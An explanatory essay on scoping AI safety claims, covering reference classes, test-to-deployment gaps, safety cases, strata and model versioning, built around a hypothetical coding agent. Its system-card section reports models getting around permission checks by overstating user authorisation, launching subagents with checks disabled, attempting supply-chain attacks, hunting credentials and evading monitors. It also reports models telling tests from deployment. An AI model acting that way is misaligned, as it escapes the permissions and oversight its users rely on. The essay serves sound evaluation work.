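# Defining the Deployments an AI Safety Claim Covers

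## Why a safety claim needs a stated class of deployments

AI developers test their models before release and publish the results, usually with a statement that the model is safe enough to use. The tests cover a limited number of tasks, under conditions the developer chose. The statement normally covers much more, since customers will use the model for tasks, and connect it to software, that the developer never tried. To judge the statement, a reader has to know which of those uses it includes and why the test results should hold for them.

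The example here is a hypothetical coding agent. It consists of a large language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. A customer assigns the agent a job, such as fixing a bug, and sets permissions for that job, which specify the files it may edit, the commands it may run and the servers it may reach. The agent then works alone for minutes or hours. Its developer claims that the agent never acts outside the permissions for its job.

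A safety property is a statement about a system's behaviour that can be true or false of a given deployment, such as "takes no action outside its permissions". The reference class is the set of deployments over which the developer claims the property. A developer who claims only that a system takes no action outside its permissions has not stated the reference class. The claim could cover only jobs like the ones the developer tried, or any job that anyone will ever assign. The broader claim needs far more evidence.

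The test distribution is the mix of cases from which the developer drew its tests. For the coding agent, suppose these were jobs in open-source projects, nearly all of them run in an isolated container with a person available to answer questions. The target distribution is the mix of cases the agent will meet in the deployments the claim covers. On each distribution, the agent has a harm rate, which is the share of cases in which it violates the property under a stated scoring rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this rate depends on the scoring rule, the threat model, how testers try to provoke the harm and how they sample cases, as well as the model. A change in any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

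### One job, several classes

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in probability theory in 1866. He observed that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. He imagined that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit. Both statistics are true and apply to an English person with consumption, but they support opposite decisions about whether to move, and neither settles how people who are both English and consumptive fare.

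In the twentieth century the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its modern form and proposed, as a working rule, using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule helps when one class contains another, as 50-year-olds include 50-year-old smokers, but it gives no answer when classes only overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) formally defines the problem as arising when an individual belongs to two classes, neither contained in the other, and the outcome has a different rate in each. In one of the paper's examples, only 10 of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99 percent, 10 percent or 33 percent, depending on whether one counts him as a spectator, a Scout or a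 Canadian.

A single coding-agent job can be in Alfred's position. Suppose a customer schedules the agent to rewrite a billing script overnight, with nobody watching, and gives it credentials for the production database. The job belongs to three classes, which are coding tasks, unattended jobs and jobs with production credentials. None of these classes contains another, because the agent also does unattended work that involves no coding, such as sorting bug reports, and some production jobs run under supervision. The customer's records, invented for this example, show the following.

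| Class | Past jobs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Unattended jobs | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Jobs with production credentials | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The highest rate is a hundred times the lowest, and nothing about the job determines which rate applies to it. The totals above also don't show the rate for jobs that fall in all three classes. Suppose there were 40 such jobs, but the customer kept only those totals. Those 40 jobs could account for all ten violations among the production jobs, or for none of them. The violation rate for the kind of job the customer is about to run could therefore be anywhere from zero to 25 percent.

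Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem, not only the theory that equates probabilities with frequencies. He separated two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is. It dissolves once we accept that probability is always relative to a condition, so that "the probability of a violation" is incomplete in the way that "to the left of" is. The second is which condition to rely on when making a decision, and Hájek conceded that this question remains. Both apply to a safety claim. Naming the reference class supplies the missing condition, but relying on that class for tonight's billing job needs a separate defence.

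Unlike a customer with one job to run, a developer makes predictions about many jobs, and Roth and Tolbert argue that having many cases helps. Two predictive models may fit the data equally well yet disagree about a large share of cases. Those cases form a reference class themselves, and sampling from it will show that at least one of the models is wrong there and can be corrected. So two equally well-supported models cannot go on disagreeing about a large part of the population, although the probability for any single individual stays as unsettled as before. The argument assumes that one can sample from the population the predictions are about, but before release a developer can usually sample only from its own tests.

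### What clean tests leave open

Imagine that the coding agent passes every test. How high could its harm rate in real use still be? Let T(x) be the share of test cases that are of kind x, D(x) the share of such cases in the target distribution, and v(x) the chance that the agent violates its permissions in a case of that kind. The two harm rates are then

h(T) = Σ T(x)·v(x)  and  h(D) = Σ D(x)·v(x).

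The two sums use the same v(x) but weight it differently, so their results can be very different. Suppose jobs with production credentials make up one in a million test cases and 30 percent of real use, and the agent oversteps in every one of them and nowhere else. Its harm rate is then one in a million on the test distribution and 30 percent on the target distribution. A developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no violation.

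The figure of 30 percent is arbitrary. If real use consisted entirely of production jobs, the harm rate would be 100 percent and the test results would look the same. If the tests contained no production jobs, no number of tests would find the harm. A clean record on the test distribution therefore does not, by itself, put an upper limit on the harm rate in the target distribution. Having too few tests is a separate problem, which leaves the rate uncertain even on the test distribution.

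To infer the deployment rate from the test rate, the developer needs a linking assumption. A simple one is that no kind of case is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests. Then D(x) ≤ k·T(x) for every x, and summing over all cases gives h(D) ≤ k·h(T). If k is 10, a test rate below one in 3,000 guarantees a deployment rate below one in 300. In the example above, k is 300,000, and 10,000 clean tests cannot bound the test rate tightly enough to give a useful bound after multiplying by 300,000.

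Another sort of linking assumption is that the agent is about as likely to overstep in the kinds of job the tests missed as in the kinds they covered. Most people mean this when they call a test set representative enough. It is harder to defend because it depends on which jobs count as alike. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that past observations alone do not determine which of their features will carry over to new cases.

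Kaur lists three requirements for any inference from tests to deployment. The sample must be large enough to detect the harm, the test inputs must represent the deployment inputs, and good results must extend beyond the particular prompts in the test. The linking assumption has to supply the second and third, because more testing of the same kind cannot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the reason in discussing AI judgements about people, such as hiring scores. If two incompatible accounts imply the same observations, more observations of that sort cannot show which is correct. For example, an agent that respects its permissions everywhere and an agent that oversteps only with production credentials will produce identical records in a test set without production credentials. Telling them apart requires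 a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that someone is prepared to justify.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats the gap between the test rate and the deployment rate as a number to estimate. In its worked example, a model schemes (works covertly against the intentions of the people in charge of it) in 5 percent of test cases, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10 percent in deployment. If separate evidence suggests that the deployment rate is 20 percentage points higher than the test rate, then the deployment rate is about 25 percent and the claim is false, even though the test rate was well under 10 percent. If nobody can estimate the gap, the claim counts as undetermined. That seems the right default, and it is stricter than the one readers of safety reports usually apply.

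The gap is a practical problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release.

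Stating the reference class lets other people see what the linking assumption is, though it does not make the assumption true. If the developer claims the property for jobs in isolated containers with a person on hand, the tests match the claim closely and the assumption is modest. If the claim extends to unattended jobs with production credentials, a reader can look up how many such jobs the tests included, find almost none, and ask what justifies extending the claim to them. A developer could shrink the class until it contains little beyond the tests. The claim would then be well supported but not very useful, and a customer with a billing script to rewrite could see that it does not apply.

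### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context, so it would have to include a premise of this kind. Regulators and operators use safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable AI models. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led engineers to doubt that following design rules was enough. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. The argument has to be about outcomes, so a list of the tests the developer ran does not qualify as a safety case.

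Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough; in their sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the model, which safeguards are running and how long the case remains valid. They expect that the scope will often be open-ended use by a wide public, which requires a stronger linking assumption.

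For the coding agent, the objective might be a harm rate below one in 10,000 jobs, the evidence might be a set of test results, and the scope might be a list of job types and permission settings. The linking assumption belongs among the arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a top-level claim that includes its limits: a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved enterprise environments. The claim specifies both the task and the setting, so anyone can check whether it covers a given use.

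Published safety cases do not always make clear which deployments they cover. Google DeepMind produced one arguing that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, and it was expected to hold "into the near future". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt by outside reviewers to assess it. The reviewers compared it with the company's safety framework and with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cites the safety case. They could not work out whether the company had relied on it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. Readers who don't know which decision an argument supports can't tell which deployments it has to cover.

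Critics have complained for years that safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and note that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does. A safety case cannot supply a missing premise, such as the class of deployments a claim covers, but a reviewer who goes through the argument step by step has a good chance of noticing that it is missing.

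### What a model can do and what it tends to do

How far a result extends also depends on the type of claim. A claim may concern capability, meaning what a model can do given suitable tools and effort, or tendency, meaning how often it does something in ordinary use. Buhl and colleagues make a related distinction between arguments that a system is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm and arguments that it will not use the capabilities it has. They expect developers to need the second kind, or effective safeguards, as models improve.

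A single success can establish a capability. Kaur expresses the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses. If a test procedure has a 5 percent false positive rate, one reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harm by 20. When the harm is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the testers used. Once a capability is established, it can be presumed present wherever the same model has the same means available.

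Inability is harder to show, but evidence of it also applies to every deployment in which the agent has less to work with than it had in testing. For example, skilled testers might give the agent better tools and more time than any customer will, and find that it still cannot break out of its container. The developer then needs to know only an upper limit on the resources available to the agent, not the exact mix of jobs. That limit can rise after release as people build better scaffolds, so the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompting, and requires a new safety case once the margin is used up.

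Tendencies have no such ordering. An agent that stays within broad permissions may exceed narrow ones that prevent it from finishing its task, and one extra line in its instructions can change how often this happens without changing its abilities. Estimating a tendency in deployment requires the target distribution, or a good argument that the test conditions were worse than any that customers will create.

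The safety claim about the coding agent mostly concerns what it tends to do, since a model that writes and runs database commands can certainly delete a table if it has access to the credentials. The developer could turn part of the claim into one about what the agent is unable to do by enforcing permissions outside the model, so that forbidden commands fail. The reference class would then have to exclude customers who run the agent without that enforcement.

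The developer should also report the two kinds of result separately. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) recommends separate scores for an agent's competence and its restraint, because a method that raises one by lowering the other is no improvement. For example, an agent that refuses every job never exceeds its permissions, but it also does no work. The paper also recommends testing with ordinary ambiguity as well as deliberate attacks, because most failures arise in everyday conditions. For the coding agent, that would mean test jobs in which a user asks it to clear out the old tables without saying which ones are old.

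## Choosing the tasks and deployment contexts the claim covers

A developer making a safety claim has to define its reference class. For the coding agent, "coding tasks" is too loose because it includes both correcting a spelling error in a help file and rewriting a live billing script. A usable scope lets a reader tell whether the claim covers any given job a customer might assign.

### Five fields to fill in

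*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes tests and deployments with the same five fields so that readers can compare them. The object is what is being evaluated, which may be a bare model, a model connected to a database, or a complete product whose output a person checks. The population is the set of cases. The conditions include the prompts, the tools and any instructions to human reviewers. The outcome is what the evaluators record. The period covers the dates and the version of the system. Wherever the two descriptions differ, evidence is needed that the difference doesn't matter.

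Reynolds requires the population to be defined by a rule for including cases, and a label such as "legal tasks" doesn't provide one. The label may cover both benchmark questions that come with all the materials needed to answer them and work at a law firm that requires finding the current law. It also raises Goodman's problem, because correct answers on the benchmark fit "good at legal reasoning" and "good at questions about a supplied text" equally well. The two descriptions agree on every test question but imply different results when a request calls for a search.

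Reynolds imagines a group of employment lawyers in Ontario who want an AI research assistant. They would authorise it for only two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee is likely to be owed. A request qualifies if it is in English, concerns Ontario law, gives the relevant dates and facts, and asks one of those questions, unless it raises a novel constitutional issue. An office manager could apply most of this rule without knowing anything about AI. The constitutional exclusion is harder to apply because it takes a lawyer to spot a novel issue, and two lawyers might disagree. The safety claim covers a frozen combination of model, database index, prompts, citation checker and review instructions, and the outcome it measures is a substantive defect that remains in the memo after a lawyer has reviewed it.

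A rule for which of the coding agent's jobs the claim covers should rely only on facts that someone can check before the job starts. If the developer limited its claim to "jobs with clear instructions", it could nearly always find something unclear in the instructions after a violation and declare the job out of scope, so the claim could almost never be shown false. The rule could instead use how long a job may run and which credentials it has, because the customer's settings show both in advance.

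*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for experiments comparing people who work with and without AI, recommends a similar statement. Researchers should specify the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which they expect their findings to hold, and what evidence they would need to extend those findings further. Until that evidence exists, a single study provides information only about the configuration it tested.

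### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles already write scopes of this kind, called operational design domains. These specify the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, such as particular types of road and weather. A system that drives safely on a motorway on a clear day may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so a safety claim about driving on motorways in clear weather does not cover those conditions.

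*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. In place of roads and weather, it lists the application, the people involved, the routes by which data enters the system and outputs leave it, the protected characteristics of the people affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors have to consider every category, even one that seems to pose no risk. For example, protected characteristics become relevant to a coding agent when a customer asks it to edit a script that screens job applicants.

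Khlaaf also objected that developers cite a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person is there to do. For the coding agent, a scope that specifies only "supervised" jobs covers both a supervisor who approves each command before it runs and one who reads a summary the next morning, even though the two offer different protection.

A general-purpose model seems to have no operational design domain, because the same model writes code, drafts contracts and answers medical questions. Khlaaf accepted that the number of applications had made the risks of such models intractable to evaluate. The proposed solution is to assess the risks separately for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

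This works well for the Ontario lawyers, who know what they want from the product and control how their staff use it. It works less well for a developer that sells access to a model, because its customers will build products that it never sees and so can't assess. The developer can publish the conditions a product must meet for the safety claim to apply, and make no claim about other products. Customers whose products don't meet the conditions then have to do their own assessment, and many presumably won't.

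### An average rate or the worst case

The claim that the agent "never" exceeds its permissions is a worst-case claim, so a single violation anywhere in the class refutes it. In the earlier notation, a worst-case claim limits the largest v(x) for any kind of job in the class, however rare that kind is. An average-case claim allows some violations but limits the harm rate in real use, Σ D(x)·v(x).

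Claims about the average and the worst case need different tests. A developer can estimate an average by sampling jobs at random in the proportions it expects. Random sampling will usually miss a rare kind of job, so for the worst case testers have to search for jobs in which the agent oversteps. If they find one in which it oversteps half the time, they have shown that the worst case is at least that bad, but they still don't know how often customers will assign such a job.

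Attackers make an average less dependable because they look for the bad cases. Once someone finds an input that works, it can go from rare to common within days, and an average measured beforehand no longer applies. OpenAI plans separately for severe cyber harm from malicious users of its GPT-6 Astra model and from unauthorised actions by the model itself. The coding agent's developer could likewise claim an average rate for ordinary customers and separately report what happened when testers planted hostile instructions in files the agent had to read.

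### A broad class or a narrow one

Mukundan and colleagues give a medical example of a claim limited to what its evidence supports. Researchers showed that a system could detect a form of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, with results close to specialists' judgments. That evidence supports relying on the system for that task. Using it to guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic needs further validation, because the patients, image quality and available medical history may differ.

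Sellers of legal research tools, by contrast, took a property of one component and claimed it for everything their products wrote. Reynolds reports that they advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the products drew their answers from authoritative databases. When researchers tested two of the leading products, they found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17 percent of queries.

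A developer can keep the class broad without relying on one overall figure by dividing it into parts, called strata, and sampling and reporting each one separately. Reynolds does this with the Ontario lawyers' two questions, each of which needs its own estimate. The division helps only if the strata separate jobs with different risks. Coding jobs would be easy to sort by programming language, but a customer would learn little from that about the danger of production credentials.

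### Planned uses and foreseeable ones

A developer also has to decide whether the claim covers only the uses it has planned. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, offers a standard for this decision. It sets out what developers who sign the code agree to do about large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

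Signatories must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, for instance with an equivalent scaffold or the same access to tools. They have to consider the products they have planned for the model, the products they are only considering, and any known uses of similar models that they can't rule out for their own. For example, if a developer knows that customers give rival agents production credentials, it can't leave jobs that involve those credentials out of its tests just because its marketing never mentions them, though it can if its own product doesn't accept them.

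Under the code's chapter, a signatory reports how it expects people to use the model, what it has assumed about the products that will contain it, and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. These three disclosures would improve almost any safety claim. If the case for safety depends on safeguards, the signatory must also test them under attack. These duties cover large-scale risks, so they would not normally apply to an agent that deletes one customer's table, but the coding agent's developer could adopt the same standard voluntarily.

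### Keeping jobs inside the boundary

Even a carefully written scope doesn't protect anyone if the product accepts tasks outside it. A vehicle can detect rain with its sensors and the end of a motorway from its map, but an AI product has to identify out-of-scope requests from their wording. The easiest approach is to describe the domain in the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) and tell the model to refuse everything else.

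In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should handle and what it must refuse, with examples of both. In each of three languages, the researchers asked every assistant 50 questions within its domain and 3,351 outside it, which they took from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They then had another model reword each off-topic question to look like something the assistant should handle, without changing what it asked.

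The test covered 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones. The table gives some of the results in English.

| Model | Accepted in-domain questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
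| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Most of these models could recognise a plain exam question as outside their scope. Several did much worse when the questions were disguised, and Llama-3.3 answered nearly every disguised question. Mistral was better at refusing out-of-scope questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. The two best performers show that a prompt can keep a model within its scope fairly well. But Lei and colleagues treat a high score as necessary, not sufficient, and they report getting flagship models to answer a coding question by disguising it further.

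Small changes in conditions had large effects on the results. Adding a reminder after each question to follow the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent. A similar reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals from 37 to 94 percent, but also lowered its acceptance of legitimate questions from 97 to 57 percent. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69 percent of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3 percent after it had already answered one.

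Lei and colleagues show that a developer can't assume every request will stay within the class just because the system prompt forbids the others. They also argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this points to weakness in its other safeguards. That seems too strong, because a bank helper that answers a history question has done little damage, and a model might treat an off-topic question more casually than a request to move money.

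The coding agent's developer can enforce much of the boundary through the scaffold, which can reject jobs that have no written permissions, exceed a time limit or come with a type of credential the claim doesn't cover. Ordinary software makes these checks, so a cleverly worded request doesn't affect them. The scaffold can't reliably detect whether a job is coding, which is a good reason to define the class by settings rather than subject matter wherever possible.

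### How two system cards from 2026 scope their results

Developers report the tests and safeguards of a released model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products built on one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) but looser safeguards, and only vetted customers have direct access to it. Anthropic states which product it used for each set of tests. It used Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to match what the public would experience.

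Labelling results as Mythos or Fable matters because the two can score differently. TechSpot reports, from Anthropic's results, that Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line coding problems. The difference in safeguards is the obvious explanation, though chance variation between runs may account for some of the gap. Anthropic describes Mythos in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none, so the product name alone doesn't fully identify the configuration Anthropic tested.

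A thorough test of the model without safeguards gives a rough upper limit on what the public could do with Fable, which is useful for judging dangerous abilities. Results about behaviour are harder to apply across deployments. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, but a company that builds a product on the model with its own system prompt can't count on that improvement.

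The finding closest to the coding agent's claim comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos. In rare cases, Mythos worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job) with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

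A completion is one response from the model, and a long job can contain hundreds of them. If every job took 500 completions, a violation rate of 0.01 percent per completion could mean a violation in as many as 5 percent of jobs. The share would be lower if violations clustered in a few jobs, and higher if the monitoring missed some. Fable has the same weights, and its extra safeguards target misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so its users should expect similar behaviour sometimes. The rate may differ because their jobs are different from Anthropic's.

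Two results for the same model can differ widely, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop people from using the model for hacking.

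These results show that in at least one kind of situation, this version of Astra without its filters sometimes goes far outside its task, and does so more often than earlier OpenAI models. They don't provide a rate for the public product, which has different safeguards, may be a different version and is used for a different mix of jobs. They also don't show how much the filters would help. OpenAI designed the filters to stop misuse by people, and only a test with them switched on could show whether they also stop an attack that no person requested. The UK AI Security Institute also disabled these filters in a separate evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It said so in its incident report, so readers can tell that the findings concern a different configuration from the one customers use.

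*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the test results by the security company Socket, describes a simulation covering a broad set of 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one for every 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, and a customer with production credentials to protect might reasonably care more about that category than about the total.

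Both comparisons can be correct, because the institute looked at one troubling situation and the larger simulation averaged over many tasks. OpenAI makes a similar distinction about whether Astra can hide its reasoning from monitors. The worrying findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, while its evaluations overall found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Since 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has also cautioned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A claim that Astra is safer or less safe than Sol is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and safeguards.

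### The coding agent's scope in full

The coding agent's developer can now replace "never acts outside its permissions" with "commits a violation in fewer than one in 10,000 jobs in each stratum," a claim that tests could support or refute. The agent and the details below are invented.

| Field | What the claim covers |
|---|---|
| Object | One named snapshot of the model, running in the developer's own scaffold, which checks permissions outside the model |
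| Population | Every job that a customer starts through that scaffold to write, change, test or review code, with a written list of permissions and a time limit of eight hours or less |
| Conditions | Instructions in English, the scaffold's standard tools, and a customer who isn't trying to provoke a violation |
| Outcome | A job counts as a violation if the agent, or any subagent it starts, attempts an action that the permissions don't allow |
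| Period | Six months from release, for this snapshot only |

An attempt counts even if the scaffold blocks it and no harm results, because it shows what the agent would have done if the check had failed. Anthropic found through monitoring that permission checks sometimes fail. The permissions are those the customer wrote, including any written additions, regardless of what the agent says the customer allowed.

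The claim excludes customers who switch off the permission checks, retrain the model or give instructions in other languages. It can also exclude other scaffolds because the developer sells the agent only as a complete product. If the developer also sold access to the model, it would know that customers were likely to build their own scaffolds, and the European code's standard would require it to test with similar ones. The rules for new versions of the model need separate treatment.

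The developer divides the class into three strata and expects the following shares of use.

| Stratum | Rule | Expected share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with production credentials | The customer supplies a credential for any live system | 5% |
| Unattended jobs, typically of several hours | No production credentials, and either nobody on hand to answer questions or a time limit above 30 minutes | 25% |
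| Short supervised tasks | No production credentials, a named person on hand to answer questions, and a time limit of 30 minutes or less | 70% |

Every job within the scope belongs to exactly one stratum. The overnight billing job runs unattended and has production credentials, and the rules count it as a production job. This classification doesn't establish how risky the job is. If unattended production jobs turned out to be much more dangerous than supervised ones, the developer would have to split the production stratum again. A job with a time limit above 30 minutes counts as unattended even if somebody promises to watch it, because few people watch a screen for hours.

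The limit has to apply to each stratum because an overall average can hide a bad one. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the harm rates for short supervised tasks, unattended jobs and production jobs, the overall rate is

h = 0.70·h₁ + 0.25·h₂ + 0.05·h₃.

Suppose the agent never oversteps in the first two strata and oversteps in one in 500 production jobs, which make up 5 percent of use. The overall rate is 0.05 × 0.002, or one in 10,000, and almost all of the developer's customers would have no reason to complain. For a customer with production jobs, the risk is 20 times the advertised figure. If production jobs grew to 20 percent of use, the overall rate would rise to one in 2,500 without any change in the agent. If every stratum's rate is limited to one in 10,000, a change in the mix of jobs can't push the overall rate above that limit, as long as the rates within the strata stay the same.

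The claim covers hostile text in the files the agent reads, but only at the rate it ordinarily appears in customers' repositories. It does not cover someone who studies the agent and writes a file to defeat it. The developer reports on such attacks separately, describing how its testers attacked the agent and how often their most successful method worked.

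## Choosing the model versions the claim covers

The safety claim about the coding agent covers one snapshot, a fixed version of the model. But customers buy the agent under a product name, and the developer can change what runs under that name at any time. After a change, the test results may describe a system that no customer is using.

### What can change under one name

The model's weights change when the developer trains it further, and even training on a narrow task can affect behaviour on other tasks. They also change under quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model costs less to run. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish these changes from changes to the system around the model. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, adjust the classifiers, add a tool, reduce the computation allowed for each answer, or change how requests are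 routed among several models.

Any of these could affect the coding agent. For example, the developer might add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to finish jobs without asking unnecessary questions. The weights would stay the same, but the agent may now guess at its permissions where it used to ask. Violations could rise even though the developer would truthfully say that the model hadn't changed.

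A deployed system can change without any update. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that a system near the limit of its computing capacity may shorten the text it passes to the model or switch off a checking step. An agent that passed its tests under light load could therefore run in a weaker configuration when demand is high.

The same model can also differ from one seller to another. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service for developers does not. Together AI and Groq both host the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI publishes the numerical precision it uses. A snapshot name usually identifies the weights at most, so a safety claim has to list the other components separately.

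### Aliases, snapshots and what outsiders can check

Many model names are aliases that point to whichever snapshot the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A customer who tested it in the first month and never changed their code would have ended up running a very different model.

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider doesn't disclose it. To assess how well outsiders can follow such changes, they scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They answered the scorecard's 29 questions using public documents and ordinary customer access. The table gives some of the results.

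| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model identifiers | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Instructions for fixing a product to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1 |
| A way for an outsider to match the served model to the tested one | 0 |

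OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested version, with a system card for Claude Opus 4.7 which states that the tests used the final released snapshot. But some of the card's results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so they don't describe how the released version behaves.

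Even when a claim names the snapshot, the customer has to trust the provider that the deployed system is the one tested. The provider supplies the model name in each reply, and no public mechanism confirms that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those in the tests. Chatbots are even harder to trace, because none of the seven providers that run one disclose which dated snapshot it uses.

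One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The zero in the last row means they searched for a counterexample and found none. Providers may still have internal records connecting tests to products. Companies that sign the EU code have to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and of how they build the model into products. The EU's AI Office can ask for these descriptions, so a regulator may be able to connect tests to products even when a customer can't.

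Better identification of model versions is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code that is computed from the deployed files and changes if they do. Customers could also periodically rerun a set of test jobs to look for changes, but by Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine providers restrict this in their terms of service. Cohere's terms explicitly mention benchmarking. The other five have broader clauses against building competing products, and it's less clear that those would stop a customer from checking a product it has bought.

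### When the EU code treats a new version as similar

Developers release new versions too often to repeat every test each time, so they need a rule for when earlier results still apply to a new version. The EU code has one in Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and lists as signatories all of the nine companies on the scorecard except Meta, DeepSeek and AI21.

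Samwald and colleagues base the rule on a safe reference model, an already accepted model that a developer may compare a new one against. The developer compares one version with another, separately for each large-scale risk, so a new version could count as similar for cyberattacks but not for loss of control.

A model can serve as a reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report.
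2. The developer has enough information about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the same assumption requires access to everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new version counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

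1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new version's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small gain in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
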